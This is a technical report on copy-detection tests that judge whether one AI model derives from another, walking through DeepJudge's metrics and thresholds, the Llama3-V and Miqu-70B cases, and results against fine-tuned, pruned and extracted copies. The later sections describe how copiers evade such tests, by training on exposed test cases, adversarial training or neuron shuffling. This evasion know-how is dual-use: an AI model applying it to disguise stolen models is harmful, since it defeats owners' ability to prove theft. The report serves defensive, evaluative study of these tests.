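# How copy-detection tests for AI models are evaded, and how the tests can be kept effective

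## What copy-detection tests are and who tries to evade them

A copy-detection test compares two AI models to judge whether one derives from the other. A company might run one if it suspects a rival of selling the company's model under another name. People also run these tests on models that anyone can download, usually to check whether a new release is as original as its makers claim.

Copying is tempting because building is expensive. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and modifying a finished model costs a small fraction of that. Records of who modified what are poor. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which presents a tool for tracing a model's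 ancestry, cite a finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent. (Most of those gaps are presumably carelessness. A tester still has to work without the records.)

### What a model consists of and how people copy it

A model is a large collection of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input. The numbers are its weights, which the *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. The procedure uses simple computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a number called its activation. Activations change with the input, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

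The last layer produces probabilities. An image classifier gives one probability for each label it knows. A language model gives one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write that last step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations the model has computed from the text so far, W and b are weights, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A tester can therefore compare two models by their weights, activations or outputs.

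Someone who has a model's weights can run them as they are, but most people change them first. Fine-tuning is further training on new data. Pruning removes the weights that matter least, usually those closest to zero, and fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by a weighted average. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

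Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights. The copier sends inputs to a "teacher" model, collects its outputs and trains a "student" on them. Researchers call this model extraction when someone does it through a commercial interface to copy the model behind it. Little data can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones.

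Definitions of a "copy" differ on whether to include a distilled student, which is a model trained on another model's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if their training started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits a test that reads weights, since a distilled student inherits none, but it doesn't help an owner whose model has been distilled. The broader usage counts a model as a copy if it derives from the owner's model through its weights or through training on its outputs, and as independent only if its makers used neither.

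### Who is involved and what they can see

The owner trained the original model, which this report calls the owner's model and many papers call the "victim" or "source" model. The operator runs the suspect model and may be a thief, a careless licensee, or someone who trained a model honestly and is now accused of copying. The tester compares the two models. In most papers the tester is the owner, which is awkward because the owner has a stake in the result, though Zhu and colleagues also have independent auditors in mind. Someone, perhaps a court or a website deciding whether to remove a model, then has to judge how much weight to give the result.

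A tester with white-box access can inspect the suspect model's weights and activations, as is normally the case when the model can be downloaded. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds grey-box access, where the tester sees only a limited part of the internal information.

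Black-box testing leaves the suspect model's operator in a strong position, because the tester depends on the operator for evidence. *SIF* (2026), a paper on fingerprints for models that handle both images and text, assumes a thief who controls the whole service and can monitor the queries, substitute the responses and alter the weights. The developer sees only inputs and outputs and does not know which of these the thief has done.

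### Watermarks, fingerprints and similarity tests

Researchers use these words loosely, though the words do refer to different things. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to give a set response to a trigger was called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

A watermark is a hidden signal in a model or its outputs that can be detected with a secret key. In *Copy, Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a watermark with DeepJudge, the testing framework they introduced in that paper. They trained a model so that its weights carried a 128-bit signature, then read the signature from each suspect model and counted the wrong bits. A copy should show few errors, whereas an unrelated model would get about half the bits wrong by chance. A watermark can identify a model's owner, but, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box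 LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out, nobody can add one to a model that has already leaked. The same paper distinguishes text watermarks, which help to show that a passage came from an AI system but do not settle who owns the model behind a service.

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model. Sometimes the owner trains it in, in which case it overlaps with a watermark and the choice of term matters little. Often the feature is already in the model and the owner only has to find it. Chen and colleagues describe a method called IPGuard, which collects inputs close to the boundary where a classifier switches from one label to another. One such input might be a blurry photograph that the owner's model only just labels "cat" rather than "dog". Independent models tend to have that boundary elsewhere, so a suspect model that gives the same labels to most of these inputs is probably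 a copy.

A similarity test measures how alike two models are, rather than looking for a single identifying mark, and checks whether unrelated models are ever that alike. The measure of likeness is called a similarity metric, though several are distances, so a lower number means the models are more alike. The inputs chosen or constructed for the comparison are called test cases. DeepJudge is a similarity test that combines the votes of six metrics. In a real case in 2024, a much simpler similarity test helped get a model withdrawn.

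### Llama3-V and Miqu-70B

On 29 May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates claimed it could train a model surpassing GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading system, for only $500. Social media users soon noticed that the model, Llama3-V, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024). In the most detailed complaint, *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the Hugging Face user pzc163 listed identical structure, code with renamed variables, and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had invented.

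Shared code does not prove shared weights, but the MiniCPM team, replying in the same thread, supplied better evidence. It found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with MiniCPM's own code once the parameters were renamed. It then tested both models on reading Chinese characters in scans of bamboo strips from the Warring States period. The team had labelled the scans itself and never released them, so outsiders had no obvious way to train this skill. The two models gave exactly the same answer on 87% of 1,000 images, while no other pair the team tried agreed on even one.

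That zero is weak evidence, because the other models had presumably never learned the script and so had no reason to agree. The shared mistakes are stronger evidence. MiniCPM's model misread 194 images and Llama3-V misread 236, with 182 in common. If the errors were independent, both models would have misread about 46 of the same images. Some images are hard for any reader, so more than 46 shared errors would be expected even without copying, but the expected number would have to be much higher to explain 182. If all the figures come from the same 1,000 images, they also imply that the two models gave the *same wrong reading* roughly 120 times.

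Two of the students apologised within days and said the team had taken the model down. Peng reports in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* that they conceded their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, which is less than the bamboo test suggests.

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted Miqu-70B, a strong language model of unknown origin, on Hugging Face. People guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", after the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, saying that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights alone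 that Miqu-70B derives from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The result is correct, but it has no bearing on the leak. Miqu descends from both Meta's model and Mistral's, and Mistral was the company with the grievance. A test can show that one model descends from another, but whether anyone had permission depends on licences and contracts.

Neither case was a hard test of the detection methods. Miqu's uploader seems to have disguised only the name. The MiniCPM team noticed that its own model, with random noise added, scored almost exactly like Llama3-V, and publicly wondered why, but adding noise and renaming variables does little to hide a copy.

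### What a good test must do, and against whom

A copy-detection test should catch copies, clear independent models, leave the owner's model unharmed, and keep working against an adversary who adapts to it. Chen and colleagues add that it should be efficient, taking far less time than training a model. For black-box tests, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists stealthiness among the standard criteria, because an operator who can recognise the test inputs can treat them differently from other users' inputs.

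If the tester requires less similarity before calling a model a copy, the test catches more copies but also wrongly flags more independent models (false positives). Bin Adil and Aamir consider false positives the worst mistake such a tool can make, so they set their thresholds to limit these and accept that some copies will go undetected. An owner whose model has just been stolen might choose a different threshold, which is a reason to set it before anyone examines the suspect model.

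Adaptation is the hardest of these requirements to check, because a suspect model can change for two different reasons. The first is ordinary modification, where people quantise a model to save money or fine-tune it for legal work without trying to evade a test. *SIF* warns that even these changes can invalidate a fingerprint. The second is an adaptive attack, which somebody designs to evade the test using knowledge of how it works. The adversary in *EverTracer* (2025) can alter the model before putting it into service, filter or disturb suspicious queries afterwards, and sacrifice a little utility (how well the model does its ordinary work) to remove the fingerprint.

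A copy-detection test that withstands ordinary fine-tuning may still fail against someone trying to evade it. Zhu and colleagues built one family of tests on assumptions that ordinary training satisfies. These tests give exact p-values (the probability that independent models would look at least this similar by chance), and they still work after extensive fine-tuning, which can shift weights throughout a model. But an adversary can defeat them by shuffling the order of the hidden neurons, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to build a separate test for use against adversaries, and it doesn't give exact p-values.

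Nasery and colleagues assume an adversary who has the model's weights and has read the published method, but does not know the random choices behind a particular owner's fingerprints. They also assume the adversary has no other model of equal quality to answer with. Without that last condition, the problem would mostly disappear, because someone who already had an equally good model would have little reason to steal one.

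Chen and colleagues expected "a long-running arms race" between owners and adversaries, in which watermarks, fingerprints and similarity tests would all play a part. The race arises because, in their view, the adversary wants a model that works like the original but that nobody can easily recognise as a copy. They thought these two aims conflict, because a better copy resembles the original more closely and so should be easier to detect.

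The dilemma is real, but less strict than that. Customers pay for good answers, while a test measures something narrower, such as the labels on some borderline images or the order of the neurons in a layer. An adversary can disguise a copy by changing what the test measures where this doesn't make the answers worse. *LiteGuard* (2026) calls such disguises "performance-preserving ownership obfuscation". The tester can respond with a new metric or new test cases, and the adversary can then look for a way around those.

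## How a test compares two models and reaches a verdict

DeepJudge is a good worked example because Chen and colleagues published every step, with enough numbers for a reader to check the verdicts. It dates from 2021–22, and they tested it only on three small image classifiers and a small recogniser for ten spoken words. The largest of these models had about 34 million weights, and Miqu-70B has some two thousand times as many, so DeepJudge's thresholds can't be assumed to hold for a language model. Its steps are still standard, though. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) breaks each of the published fingerprinting schemes for image classifiers into the same three parts: a way to choose inputs, a way to represent the answers, and a rule for deciding.

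In DeepJudge, the tester picks some ordinary inputs, called seeds, and alters them to make test cases. Both models process the test cases, and up to six metrics measure how far apart the models are. The tester compares each distance with a threshold derived from models known to be independent, and the verdict is whatever the majority of the metrics indicate.

### Choosing seeds and making test cases

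The seeds come from the owner's test data. DeepJudge picks inputs that the owner's model labels with high confidence, measured by squaring the probability of each label and adding the squares. An input scores 1 if the model gives one label a probability of 100%, and 0.5 if two labels get 50% each. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the model has learned such inputs well, so they should carry more of its distinctive features. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for a reason I find easier to check. Unrelated models also label these inputs correctly and by a wide margin, so they tend to keep the right label after a small alteration, while a copy may not.

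With black-box access, the tester alters each seed into an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that a model mislabels it. The default method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the owner's model to calculate the gradient, meaning the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the model's error fastest. It then repeats a small step:

new image = clip(old image + step size × sign(gradient))

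"Clip" limits how far each pixel can differ from its value in the seed. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Chen and colleagues used ten steps and changed no pixel by more than 3% of its full range, so a person would still recognise the frog or lorry in the picture.

These images can expose a copy for the same reason that IPGuard's can. They lie near the boundaries between labels in the owner's model, and independent models tend to have their boundaries elsewhere. An adversarial example sits just across such a boundary. A fine-tuned copy starts with the owner's weights, so its boundary has usually moved only a little and the copy makes the same mistake, while an independent model usually still labels the image correctly. A distilled student has new weights, but it learned from the owner's probabilities, which carry some information about where the boundary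 lies.

A tester with white-box access can generate inputs that target single neurons. For each neuron in a chosen layer of the owner's model, DeepJudge picks a random seed, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's output, and adjusts the pixels to raise that output. It repeats the calculation and adjustment up to 1,000 times, stopping when the output passes a set level. For the image models, Chen and colleagues set this level at three times the neuron's highest output on any training input. For the speech model, they used the highest output itself. The resulting inputs do not look like photographs of anything and have no correct label.

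Two unrelated neurons might produce similar numbers by accident on ordinary inputs. This is less likely on an input that drives a neuron in the owner's model to an extreme. The neuron in the same position in a copy has nearly the same incoming weights, so it should also respond strongly, while the one in an independent model has probably learned to respond to something else. Chen and colleagues found that layers near the input work best because fine-tuning changes them least. Using those layers also cut the computation needed for testing by about a factor of ten.

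These steps are quick compared with training a model. Making black-box test cases from 1,000 seeds took less than four minutes even for the largest model, and the slowest white-box run took about 1.2 hours. The owner can reuse the test cases on any number of suspect models.

### Measuring six distances

On all six metrics, zero means that the models behave identically on whatever the metric measures. Two of them need only the suspect model's answers. Robustness distance (RobD) compares how often the two models label the adversarial examples correctly:

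RobD = | suspect's accuracy on the test cases − owner's accuracy on the test cases |

The owner's model gets almost all of these inputs wrong, because the tester built them to fool it. RobD is therefore close to the suspect's accuracy on them. A suspect that shares the owner's mistakes scores near 0, and one that avoids them scores near 1. The tester needs only labels to calculate RobD.

Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) uses the full list of probabilities. If p is the owner's list for a test case, q is the suspect's and m is the average of the two, then

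JSD = average over test cases of ½ [K(p, m) + K(q, m)], where K(p, m) = Σ p · log(p/m)

K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one list of probabilities approximates another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) can show more about how similar two models are than a comparison of their labels can. For example, two models might both answer "cat", but one might rank "dog" a close second and the other "frog".

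The other four metrics require the suspect's internal values. Let a(x) be the output of one neuron in the owner's model on test case x, and b(x) the output of the neuron in the same position in the suspect. Neuron output distance (NOD) and neuron activation distance (NAD) are

NOD = average over test cases of | a(x) − b(x) |

NAD = average over test cases of | S(a(x)) − S(b(x)) |

where S is 1 if the neuron's output exceeds a fixed level and 0 otherwise. NOD measures how much the outputs differ, and NAD measures how often one neuron is "on" while its counterpart is "off".

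The last two metrics cover a whole layer. Layer output distance (LOD) treats the outputs of all the neurons in the layer as one long list, A(x) for the owner and B(x) for the suspect, and takes the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists:

LOD = average over test cases of ‖ A(x) − B(x) ‖

Layer activation distance (LAD) is the average NAD of all neurons in the layer. By these formulas, NAD and LAD cannot exceed 1, but the published figures go up to 64, so they are presumably percentages.

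The four white-box metrics compare neurons by position, which makes sense only if the two models have the same architecture and keep their neurons in the same order. These metrics therefore cannot be used when a thief has retrained the stolen model into a different architecture.

### Setting thresholds and counting votes

To interpret a distance of 0.5 between two models, a tester must know how far apart unrelated models usually are. For this reason, Godinot and colleagues point out, every scheme they surveyed needs a pool of unrelated models. Chen and colleagues trained 24 such models for CIFAR-10, all with the owner's architecture. Twelve used the same data as the owner's model but started from different random weights, and twelve used a separate half of the data.

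From the distances between these models and the owner's model, they calculated a lower bound at 99% confidence, using a one-tailed t-test. The threshold for each metric is then

threshold = α × lower bound

where α is a "relaxing parameter" that they set to 0.9 for the black-box metrics and 0.6 for the white-box ones. A distance at or below the threshold counts as a vote for "copy".

The paper's formula implies that lowering α reduces false positives and misses more copies, although the paper says that the false-positive rate rises as α decreases. For RobD on CIFAR-10, an α of 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.816, and an α of 0.5 would give about 0.453. An independent model would have to be much closer to the owner's model to fall below the lower threshold and be wrongly flagged, but more copies would also stay above it and be missed.

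The 99% is also less protective than it sounds. Dividing the threshold, 0.816, by α, 0.9, gives the lower bound, 0.907. The twelve models with different starting weights had an average RobD of 0.920 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so the bound is less than one standard deviation below their average. It appears to be a bound on the *average* distance of independent models, and individual distances vary much more than that average. If the distances follow a bell curve, about a quarter of independent models would fall below 0.907. Most of the protection comes from α, which moves the threshold to nearly five standard deviations below the average. Chen and colleagues chose α based on how their independent models behaved.

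Those same models then served as the controls in the reported results. None received a single vote, but a threshold fitted to a group of models will usually clear that group, so the result is weak evidence about models outside it.

The verdict is "copy" if more than half of the available metrics vote for it:

share of votes = votes for "copy" ÷ number of metrics used

With black-box access there are only two metrics, so both must agree and a tie clears the suspect. The white-box metrics alone require three votes out of four, and all six together require four. These votes overlap a good deal. LAD is an average of NAD, and LOD and NOD both measure raw outputs, so unanimity among the four white-box metrics is closer to two pieces of evidence than to four. (Chen and colleagues themselves expected others to develop better rules than a simple majority.)

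Here is a full verdict for CIFAR-10. The copy is the owner's model with all its layers fine-tuned, which reduced its accuracy from 84.8% to 79.9%. The independent model was trained on the owner's data but from different starting weights. The distances are averages over six copies and twelve independent models.

| Metric | Fine-tuned copy | Threshold | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobD | 0.192 | 0.816 | 0.920 |
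| JSD | 0.162 | 0.537 | 0.603 |
| NOD | 0.15 | 1.79 | 3.09 |
| NAD | 0.30 | 6.14 | 10.94 |
| LOD | 0.74 | 6.89 | 11.85 |
| LAD | 0.21 | 3.01 | 5.41 |

A black-box tester would see only the first two rows. The copy's RobD of 0.192 is below the 0.816 threshold and its JSD of 0.162 is below the 0.537 threshold, so it gets both votes and is judged a copy. The independent model is above both thresholds, so it gets no votes and is not judged a copy. These RobD scores mean that the copy correctly labelled about a fifth of the images built to fool the owner's model, while the independent model correctly labelled more than nine-tenths of them. White-box access considerably widens the gap between the two models but changes neither verdict.

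### How far past the boundary to go

The verdict depends heavily on how the tester made the test cases. Chen and colleagues repeated the RobD measurement on the same kinds of models with other generators. These included FGSM, which takes one large step where PGD takes several small ones, and CW (named after Carlini and Wagner), which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label.

| Generator | Fine-tuned copy | Threshold | Independent model |
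|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.999 |
| PGD, one-third of the usual alteration | 0.733 | 0.886 | 0.989 |
| PGD, usual settings | 0.192 | 0.816 | 0.920 |
| FGSM | 0.261 | 0.583 | 0.662 |
| PGD, three times the usual alteration | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.573 |

With CW test cases, the average fine-tuned copy scores just above the threshold and passes as independent. This happens because a CW image lies barely across the decision boundary of the owner's model, so even a slight shift of the boundary during fine-tuning puts the image back on the correct side. The last row shows the opposite problem, where large alterations fool the copy almost every time but also fool independent models on roughly two images in five, so the gap between the groups shrinks again.

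Yang and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. They first find the smallest alteration that changes the owner's label, using CW, and then stretch it by a factor τ to carry the image further past the boundary. The factor should satisfy

1 + 2ε / (c · d) < τ < m / (2 · L · d)

The size of the smallest alteration is d. On the left, ε is the most that a copier's changes shift the model's scores at the test case, and c is how steeply the owner's scores change at the boundary. The test case has to lie far enough past the boundary that this shift doesn't undo the model's mistake. On the right, m is the smallest margin by which independent models favour the correct label, and L is how quickly their scores can change as the image changes. If d exceeds the right-hand side, independent models may make the same mistake.

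Nobody can measure ε, m or L over every possible copy and every possible independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimated them from six of each. When they estimated cautiously, taking a low value for m (the 10th or 20th percentile) and a correspondingly high one for L, there was no room between the two limits and no test cases qualified. Median values produced 56 test cases and an AUC of 0.957. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy looks more like the owner's model than a randomly chosen independent model does; guessing gives 0.5.) The formula explains the trade-off well, but its apparent guarantee no longer holds when the estimates are loose enough to produce test cases.

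I think the threshold deserves part of the blame for the CW result. Chen and colleagues concluded that CW fails to distinguish copies from independent models, yet their independent models barely varied (a standard deviation of 0.002 around 0.999), while the fine-tuned copies had a standard deviation of 0.028 around 0.905. The two groups hardly overlap. The fixed factor of 0.9 simply put the threshold too low. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, set thresholds from copies as well as independent models:

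threshold = (μ₁/σ₁ + μ₂/σ₂) / (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for known copies, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for independent models. This places the threshold the same number of standard deviations from each group. Applied to the CW figures it gives about 0.993, roughly three standard deviations from both, and the fine-tuned copies would no longer escape. The price is that the tester has to decide beforehand which kinds of copy to include, and a thief may use another kind.

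A tester can also skip adversarial examples altogether. Godinot and colleagues proposed using natural images that the owner's model happens to get wrong, and checking whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. The MiniCPM team's bamboo strips owed much of their force to the same kind of evidence. An exact copy always matches. For a different model, the probability that one such image reveals the difference is at least

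(δ − (1 − accuracy of suspect)) / (1 − accuracy of owner)

where δ is how often the two models disagree on ordinary images. Suppose both are 85% accurate and disagree on 20% of images. A random image then separates them 20% of the time, while an image that the owner's model gets wrong does so at least a third of the time. With a budget of 100 queries, this simple method matched or beat most of the more elaborate schemes that Godinot and colleagues tried, including those that rely on adversarial examples.

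### Results on fine-tuned and pruned copies

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the owner's models by updating only the last layer, updating every layer, or resetting the last layer to random values and then updating every layer. They also pruned either 20% or 60% of the weights and fine-tuned what remained. DeepJudge identified the copies in all cases on all four datasets. Based on the average distances, every metric indicated a copy. On CIFAR-10, each black-box metric perfectly separated 30 copies from 24 independent models.

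Resetting the last layer and pruning 60% of the weights made copies hardest to recognise, since these change the model most, but even those copies had scores far from the thresholds. On the image set ImageNet, the reset lowered the copy's accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the test still identified it as a copy. IPGuard failed to identify most of the same copies, as did a watermark that relied on trigger images.

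These are good results on what has turned out to be the easy part of the problem. In Godinot and colleagues' comparison, every method caught every fine-tuned copy while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of unrelated models, including one method that just sent randomly chosen images. IPGuard was also among those methods, yet Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.741 for it against fine-tuning. Both results can be right, because "fine-tuning" covers anything from slight adjustment to long retraining, and the results also depend on which independent models are chosen. Perfect separation in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how the same test would do in another.

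Geng and colleagues used a harder set of models, with 120 copies and 120 independent models from six architectures. Their method, which places test cases near the point where all the decision boundaries of the owner's model meet, achieved AUCs between 0.854 and 0.963. They did not include DeepJudge in that comparison, so we don't know whether it would still get a perfect score.

Park, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) ran the only outside trial of DeepJudge itself, in *DeepTaster*. They reran the four white-box metrics on a larger CIFAR-10 model and chose thresholds generous to DeepJudge after seeing the results. DeepJudge caught all the fine-tuned and pruned copies but none of the copies transferred to another dataset, though Chen and colleagues had detected a transferred model in their own trial. On average, two of the four metrics indicated copying for the transferred copies, one short of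 the three that the rule required.

Park and colleagues also counted any model trained on the owner's stolen data as a copy, and reported that DeepJudge missed most of these. But if a copy is defined as a model that used the owner's weights or outputs, these models are all independent, and DeepJudge was right to clear the ones it did. Its errors were the models it flagged. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 10% of the models trained on part of the stolen data and 40% of those trained on a mixture of stolen and new data. Data theft may well be illegal, but this kind of similarity test is the wrong tool for proving it.

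### Extracted copies, and whether better copies are easier to catch

Model extraction is harder to detect because the copy inherits no weights. Chen and colleagues tried three published extraction methods. All three train the copy on the probabilities that the owner's model outputs, and they differ mainly in where the queries come from. Jacobian-based augmentation (JBA) starts with a few real inputs and synthesises variations, Knockoff Nets uses a related public dataset, and ES Attack synthesises inputs from random noise. The copier knew the architecture of the owner's model but not its weights or training data. Thresholds are in brackets below.

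| Dataset (owner's accuracy) | Method | Copy's accuracy | RobD | JSD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (98.5%) | JBA | 83.6% | 0.866 (0.852) | 0.596 (0.538) | Missed |
| | Knockoff | 94.8% | 0.491 | 0.273 | Caught |
| | ES Attack | 88.7% | 0.175 | 0.141 | Caught |
| CIFAR-10 (84.8%) | JBA | 40.3% | 0.497 (0.816) | 0.541 (0.537) | Missed |
| | Knockoff | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | Caught |
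| | ES Attack | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | Caught |
| Spoken words (94.9%) | JBA | 40.1% | 0.381 (0.727) | 0.470 (0.405) | Missed |
| | Knockoff | 86.6% | 0.618 | 0.303 | Caught |

ES Attack never produced a usable speech model. Extraction removed both kinds of watermark that Chen and colleagues tried, so DeepJudge did better than the alternatives they compared it with. But DeepJudge missed all three JBA copies. Chen and colleagues reply that these copies were 15 to 55 percentage points less accurate than the originals and hardly count as successful thefts. That is fair for the two that were right only 40% of the time, but the third, a digit reader with 84% accuracy, is less clearly a failure.

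The two 40% models reveal a weakness in RobD. Both received a vote for "copy" on that metric, most likely because they were bad at labelling images or words in general, including adversarial ones. RobD compares the overall accuracy of the two models being compared, not whether they made the *same* mistakes, so an inaccurate independent model could also get a "copy" vote. The experiments did not test this, because all the independent models were about as accurate as the owner's.

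Chen and colleagues took the extraction results as support for their view that a better copy is easier to detect. Within both Knockoff and ES Attack, the results fit that view, since both distances from the owner's model fell as the copies improved. But on digits and CIFAR-10, Knockoff's final copy was more accurate than ES Attack's and yet further from the owner's model by both metrics, which counts against the view. Of the copies caught on CIFAR-10, Knockoff's also came closest to the RobD threshold.

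The independent models are an even simpler counterexample to the idea that an accurate model must be similar to the owner's. They are as accurate as the owner's model but less similar to it than any successful copy is.

What "better" means is therefore the crux. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes two aims that a copier might have. One is task accuracy, or giving correct answers. The other is fidelity, or giving the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. The paper calls accuracy the easiest of the goals it considers, because the copy doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) classes Knockoff as an accuracy attack, which may be why its copies were good at the task and still fairly distant. (The same paper classes JBA as a fidelity attack,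 so a copier's aim is no guarantee of the result.)

Fidelity is hard to achieve. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that even when the copier had all the original training data and settings, the replica agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time, because training involves chance.

If "better" means higher fidelity, the claim is true almost by definition, since fidelity is close to what RobD and JSD are meant to measure. A perfect replica would have a distance of zero. But a thief who wants to sell a service needs only accuracy, and so faces the dilemma only to the extent that the copying method reproduces the original model's mistakes along with its skill.

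Later tests have not closed this gap. Yang and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.979 against fine-tuning but 0.756 against distillation, which was still better than the six other methods they tried. Detection also depends heavily on what the owner's service reveals. The best method in Godinot and colleagues' comparison caught 81% of extracted copies at a false-positive rate of at most 5% when the copier could see probabilities, and 59% when the copier saw only labels.

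## When the adversary knows the test

The copiers in those experiments weren't trying to fool DeepJudge, but Chen and colleagues also tested four kinds of copy whose makers knew something about it. All four started from the weights of the CIFAR-10 model, which labels 84.8% of ordinary test images correctly. The adversary had the metrics and the test cases for two of them, and only the metrics for the other two. An owner should assume that an adversary knows at least the metrics, because Chen and colleagues published their code.

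| Copy | Accuracy | RobD | JSD | NOD | NAD | LOD | LAD | Black-box votes | White-box votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exposed black-box cases | 81.4% | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Trained on exposed white-box cases | 71.9% | 0.519 | 0.372 | 3.11 | 1.94 | 11.62 | 1.89 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Adversarially trained | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0.637 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 0.75 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
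| Transferred to a new task | 93.3% (new task) | – | – | 0.85 | 1.08 | 2.58 | 0.64 | – | 4 of 4 |
| Threshold | | 0.816 | 0.537 | 1.79 | 6.14 | 6.89 | 3.01 | | |

As before, a distance at or below the threshold is a vote for "copy".

### Training on the exposed test cases

An adversary who obtains the black-box test cases can label them correctly, mix them with ordinary training images and fine-tune the stolen model on both. The copy then stops making the owner's mistakes on the images the tester will use. When this was tested, both black-box metrics failed to detect the copy, which lost 3.4 points of accuracy and ended at 81.4%. Evasion itself accounts for less than that loss, because the copies that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without trying to evade detection averaged only 79.9%.

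The copy's distances from the owner's model were suspiciously large. Its RobD of 0.985 means that it labelled at least 98.5% of the altered images correctly, compared with about 92% for independent models, even though its accuracy on ordinary images was only 81.4%. Its JSD was also higher than the average for independent models, so it looked less related to the owner's model than an unrelated model does. DeepJudge treats only small distances as evidence of copying. A tester could add an upper limit, but an adversary who knew about it could stop training sooner.

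The white-box test cases have no correct labels, so the adversary used the labels that the owner's model gave them and tried to make the copy's internal values diverge while it still classified well. This was much less successful. Accuracy fell to 71.9%, and only NOD and LOD, the two metrics that compare raw outputs, failed, reaching the level of independent models. NAD and LAD, which record whether neurons are on or off, stayed well below their thresholds. This is probably because these inputs drive a neuron to an extreme, so its output can change a lot without the neuron switching off.

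Chen and colleagues argue that a large network has enough spare capacity to memorise new answers to a fixed set of images, but that changing the on-off state of all its hidden neurons is almost impossible without completely retraining it. Their attacks on rival methods fit this argument. They erased a watermark that relied on trigger images and defeated IPGuard, and both copies kept an accuracy of about 82%. Erasing the 128-bit signature from a model's weights left an accuracy of 71%. In these trials, changing a model's answers on chosen inputs left it more accurate than changing its internals did. But the argument applies only to an adversary who relies on training, and later attacks defeated white-box metrics by rearranging the weights, as the section on disguised weights explains.

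### Adversarial training and transfer to a new task

An adversary who doesn't have the test cases can still work out what kind of input to expect. In adversarial training, a standard way to make a classifier harder to fool, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the model and trains it to label them correctly, until small alterations rarely change its answers. Chen and colleagues gave their adversary the PGD settings and 20% of the original training data. The adversarially trained copy defeated both black-box metrics, but its accuracy fell to 74.5%, which they attribute to a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

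Losing ten points of accuracy is a serious drawback for a commercial thief, but the loss may not always be that large. Park and colleagues developed DeepTaster to recognise models trained on an owner's data. They tested it against a form of adversarial training intended to preserve accuracy, using very small alterations. DeepTaster caught nine out of ten models when adversarial examples made up 1% of the training set, and six out of ten when they made up 5% or more. The models' accuracy stayed at about 70% throughout. Those models were not copies, so the result shows only that mild adversarial training can disturb a test that relies on adversarial examples.

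Adversarial training has also worked against other black-box tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 model, and six earlier methods had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.78. Geng and colleagues tried four of the same methods on the same architecture and dataset and got AUCs between 0.03 and 0.53. An AUC of 0.03 is far worse than guessing and means that nearly every adversarially trained copy looked less like the owner's model than an independent model did, the same reversal as in the copy trained on exposed cases. The method that scored 0.03 in Geng and colleagues' paper scored 0.74 in Yang and colleagues', so a single figure for resistance to adversarial training means little without the details of the training.

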